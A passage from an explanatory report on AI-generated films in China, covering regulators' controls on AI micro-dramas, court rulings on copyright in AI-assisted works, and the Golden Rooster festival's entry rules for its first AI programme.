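In April, Gong asked for supportive policies and more tolerance when problems arose. Controls on short AI works were already tightening. The China Securities Journal reported that a new filing rule for AI comic-dramas took effect on 1 April. On 7 April, Hongguo began its own clean-up and blocked or removed 3,522 low-quality comic-dramas in a week.

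Regulators particularly dislike *mogai*, adaptations that badly distort familiar works. On 1 January, they began a month-long campaign against AI *mogai* videos based on classic literature, historical and revolutionary dramas, and national heroes, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator plans monthlong crackdown on AI-manipulated videos* (2025). In September, Liu said AI *mogai* was strictly forbidden.

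*Beyond Wukong* adapts an old sequel to one of China's best-known classics, and it won approval and a prime-time slot. The regulator evidently objects to distorting classics, not to every AI version of them. But the boundary is vague, which is a risk for producers because familiar stories are the safest way to attract an audience.

Liu also said that people must check the key stages of production and the finished programme. On 5 November, another official told a forum on micro-dramas that platforms must have humans review everything before release, Xinhua reported. There are about 1,800 new titles a day. If each ran for an hour and a reviewer could watch six hours a day, watching every title once would take 300 full-time reviewers. The actual number would be higher because each platform that carries a low-budget title must review it separately.

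The official described the policy as supporting live-action micro-dramas and regulating AI ones. Live-action works are to get help with funding, recommendations and awards. He said the regulation was meant to keep the number of AI dramas steady and raise their quality, not to stop their development. The policy concerns micro-dramas, so it may affect long AI works less, but the aim of keeping numbers steady is hard to reconcile with Gong's hope for a hundred times as many works.

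### Who owns a generated film

Under China's Copyright Law, the producer owns the copyright in a film or television drama. The writer and director have a right to credit and to the pay in their contracts. An AI model can't be an author, so legal protection depends mainly on whether people contributed enough creative work.

Courts have decided this case by case, mostly for still pictures:

| Disputed work | Court | What the claimant could show | Protected? |
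|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-market article by Tencent's Dreamwriter software (2019) | Nanshan District, Shenzhen | staff had chosen the data, templates and style | yes |
| Portrait of a young woman (2023) | Beijing Internet Court | detailed prompts, settings and successive adjustments | yes |
| Heart-shaped art installation by a river (2024) | Changshu, Jiangsu | repeated prompting, then editing in Photoshop | yes, but only the picture |
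| Butterfly-shaped children's chair (made public in 2025) | Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu | no original records of the process | no |
| Cat-themed crystal pendant (made public in 2025) | Beijing Internet Court | only a reconstruction made afterwards | no |

The best-known case concerns a portrait that Li Yunkai, an intellectual property lawyer, made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. A blogger used it without permission. The court held that Li's choice of prompts and settings reflected his own aesthetic judgement, but awarded him only 500 yuan.

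In the chair case, the claimant had also written prompts, but she couldn't reproduce the pictures or document how she had adjusted them. The court in the pendant case went further and refused to accept a later simulation as proof of what the user had originally done. Claimants therefore need records, made at the time of creation, of their ideas, their instructions, and how they selected and changed the results.

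A feature film should pass this test more easily than a single picture because people write the script, design the characters, choose among thousands of clips and edit them into a story. Even if a court refused to protect some of the clips, the film as a whole would very probably qualify. This is a prediction, since none of these cases involved a feature.

Individual parts of a film are harder to protect than the whole. If DaMeng had kept its sketches, prompts and rejected versions, it would have a strong claim against a rival that copied one of the 200 monsters designed for *Qitan*. Its claim would be weak if an employee had typed a sentence and accepted the third result. The monsters' written biographies would help protect the text, but not necessarily the pictures.

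This matters for Gong's promise that creators on his open platform will own their intellectual property. Small teams working fast are probably the least likely to keep good records. *AI剧集“上星”，合规管理面临新挑战* (2026), a newspaper article about *Taohuatan Ji*, reports experts' calls for a system to establish who owns digital assets and who may use them. The government's *2026年知识产权强国建设推进计划* (2026) tells officials to speed up a revision of the Copyright Law's implementing regulations. The revision could clarify the legal position, but the plan's item on it doesn't mention AI.

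### The Golden Rooster festival's entry rules

The China Golden Rooster and Hundred Flowers Film Festival, home of one of the country's main film awards, has the clearest public test of what counts as an AI film. It added its first AI programme in 2026, and its September call for entries required AI to have generated at least 50% of the images and features to run at least 60 minutes.

全天候科技 reports that entrants also had to submit the chain of models and tools they used, their main prompts, an account of the generation process and screenshots of the project files. The festival then checked this material. Courts ask for very similar material in copyright disputes, so a team that prepares a proper entry also collects much of the evidence it would need in such a case.

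The programme had three tracks: stories conceived for AI, live action combined with AI, and AI animation. It shortlisted 20 films and named *Helong* its AI work of the year, according to Fujian Daily. iQIYI announced that the shortlist included its entry, which used Nadou Pro to revive a 90-year-old lost film.

A 72-hour contest also drew applications from 287 teams, 20 of which took part. 吴 (2026), in *金鸡百花电影节首次设立AI单元 72小时创作挑战展现影像制作新可能*, reports that a representative of the winning team had made documentaries for many years. This fits the view that trained filmmakers keep an advantage, though one short film is little evidence about feature films.

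These honours were separate from the Golden Rooster Awards. Xinhua's *Top honors unveiled at China's Golden Rooster Awards* (2026) lists no AI category among the main winners announced the following evening. The festival has officially recognised AI films but hasn't yet given them the same status as other films.

Its definition of an AI film is also much looser than the companies' "fully AI-produced":

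| Standard | How much must AI generate? | Does anyone outside the company check? |
|---|---|---|
| National labelling measures | no minimum share | platforms check files and declarations |
| Golden Rooster AI programme | at least 50% of the images | yes, from tools, prompts and project records |
| "Fully AI-produced" | all of the images | not necessarily |

A 60-minute film with 30 minutes of camera footage could enter the festival, but it wouldn't be fully AI-produced. The 50% rule is also hard to apply to a shot of a real actor in front of a generated city, because counting the whole shot as generated would give a very different total from counting only the background.

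Neither definition limits human writing, voices or acting, so the *Soul Ferry* films could meet both. The festival has the advantage of requiring entrants to submit project records. If Tencent entered its 90-minute film, these records could show how much of the picture AI made, but the festival would need more information to determine who did the acting.
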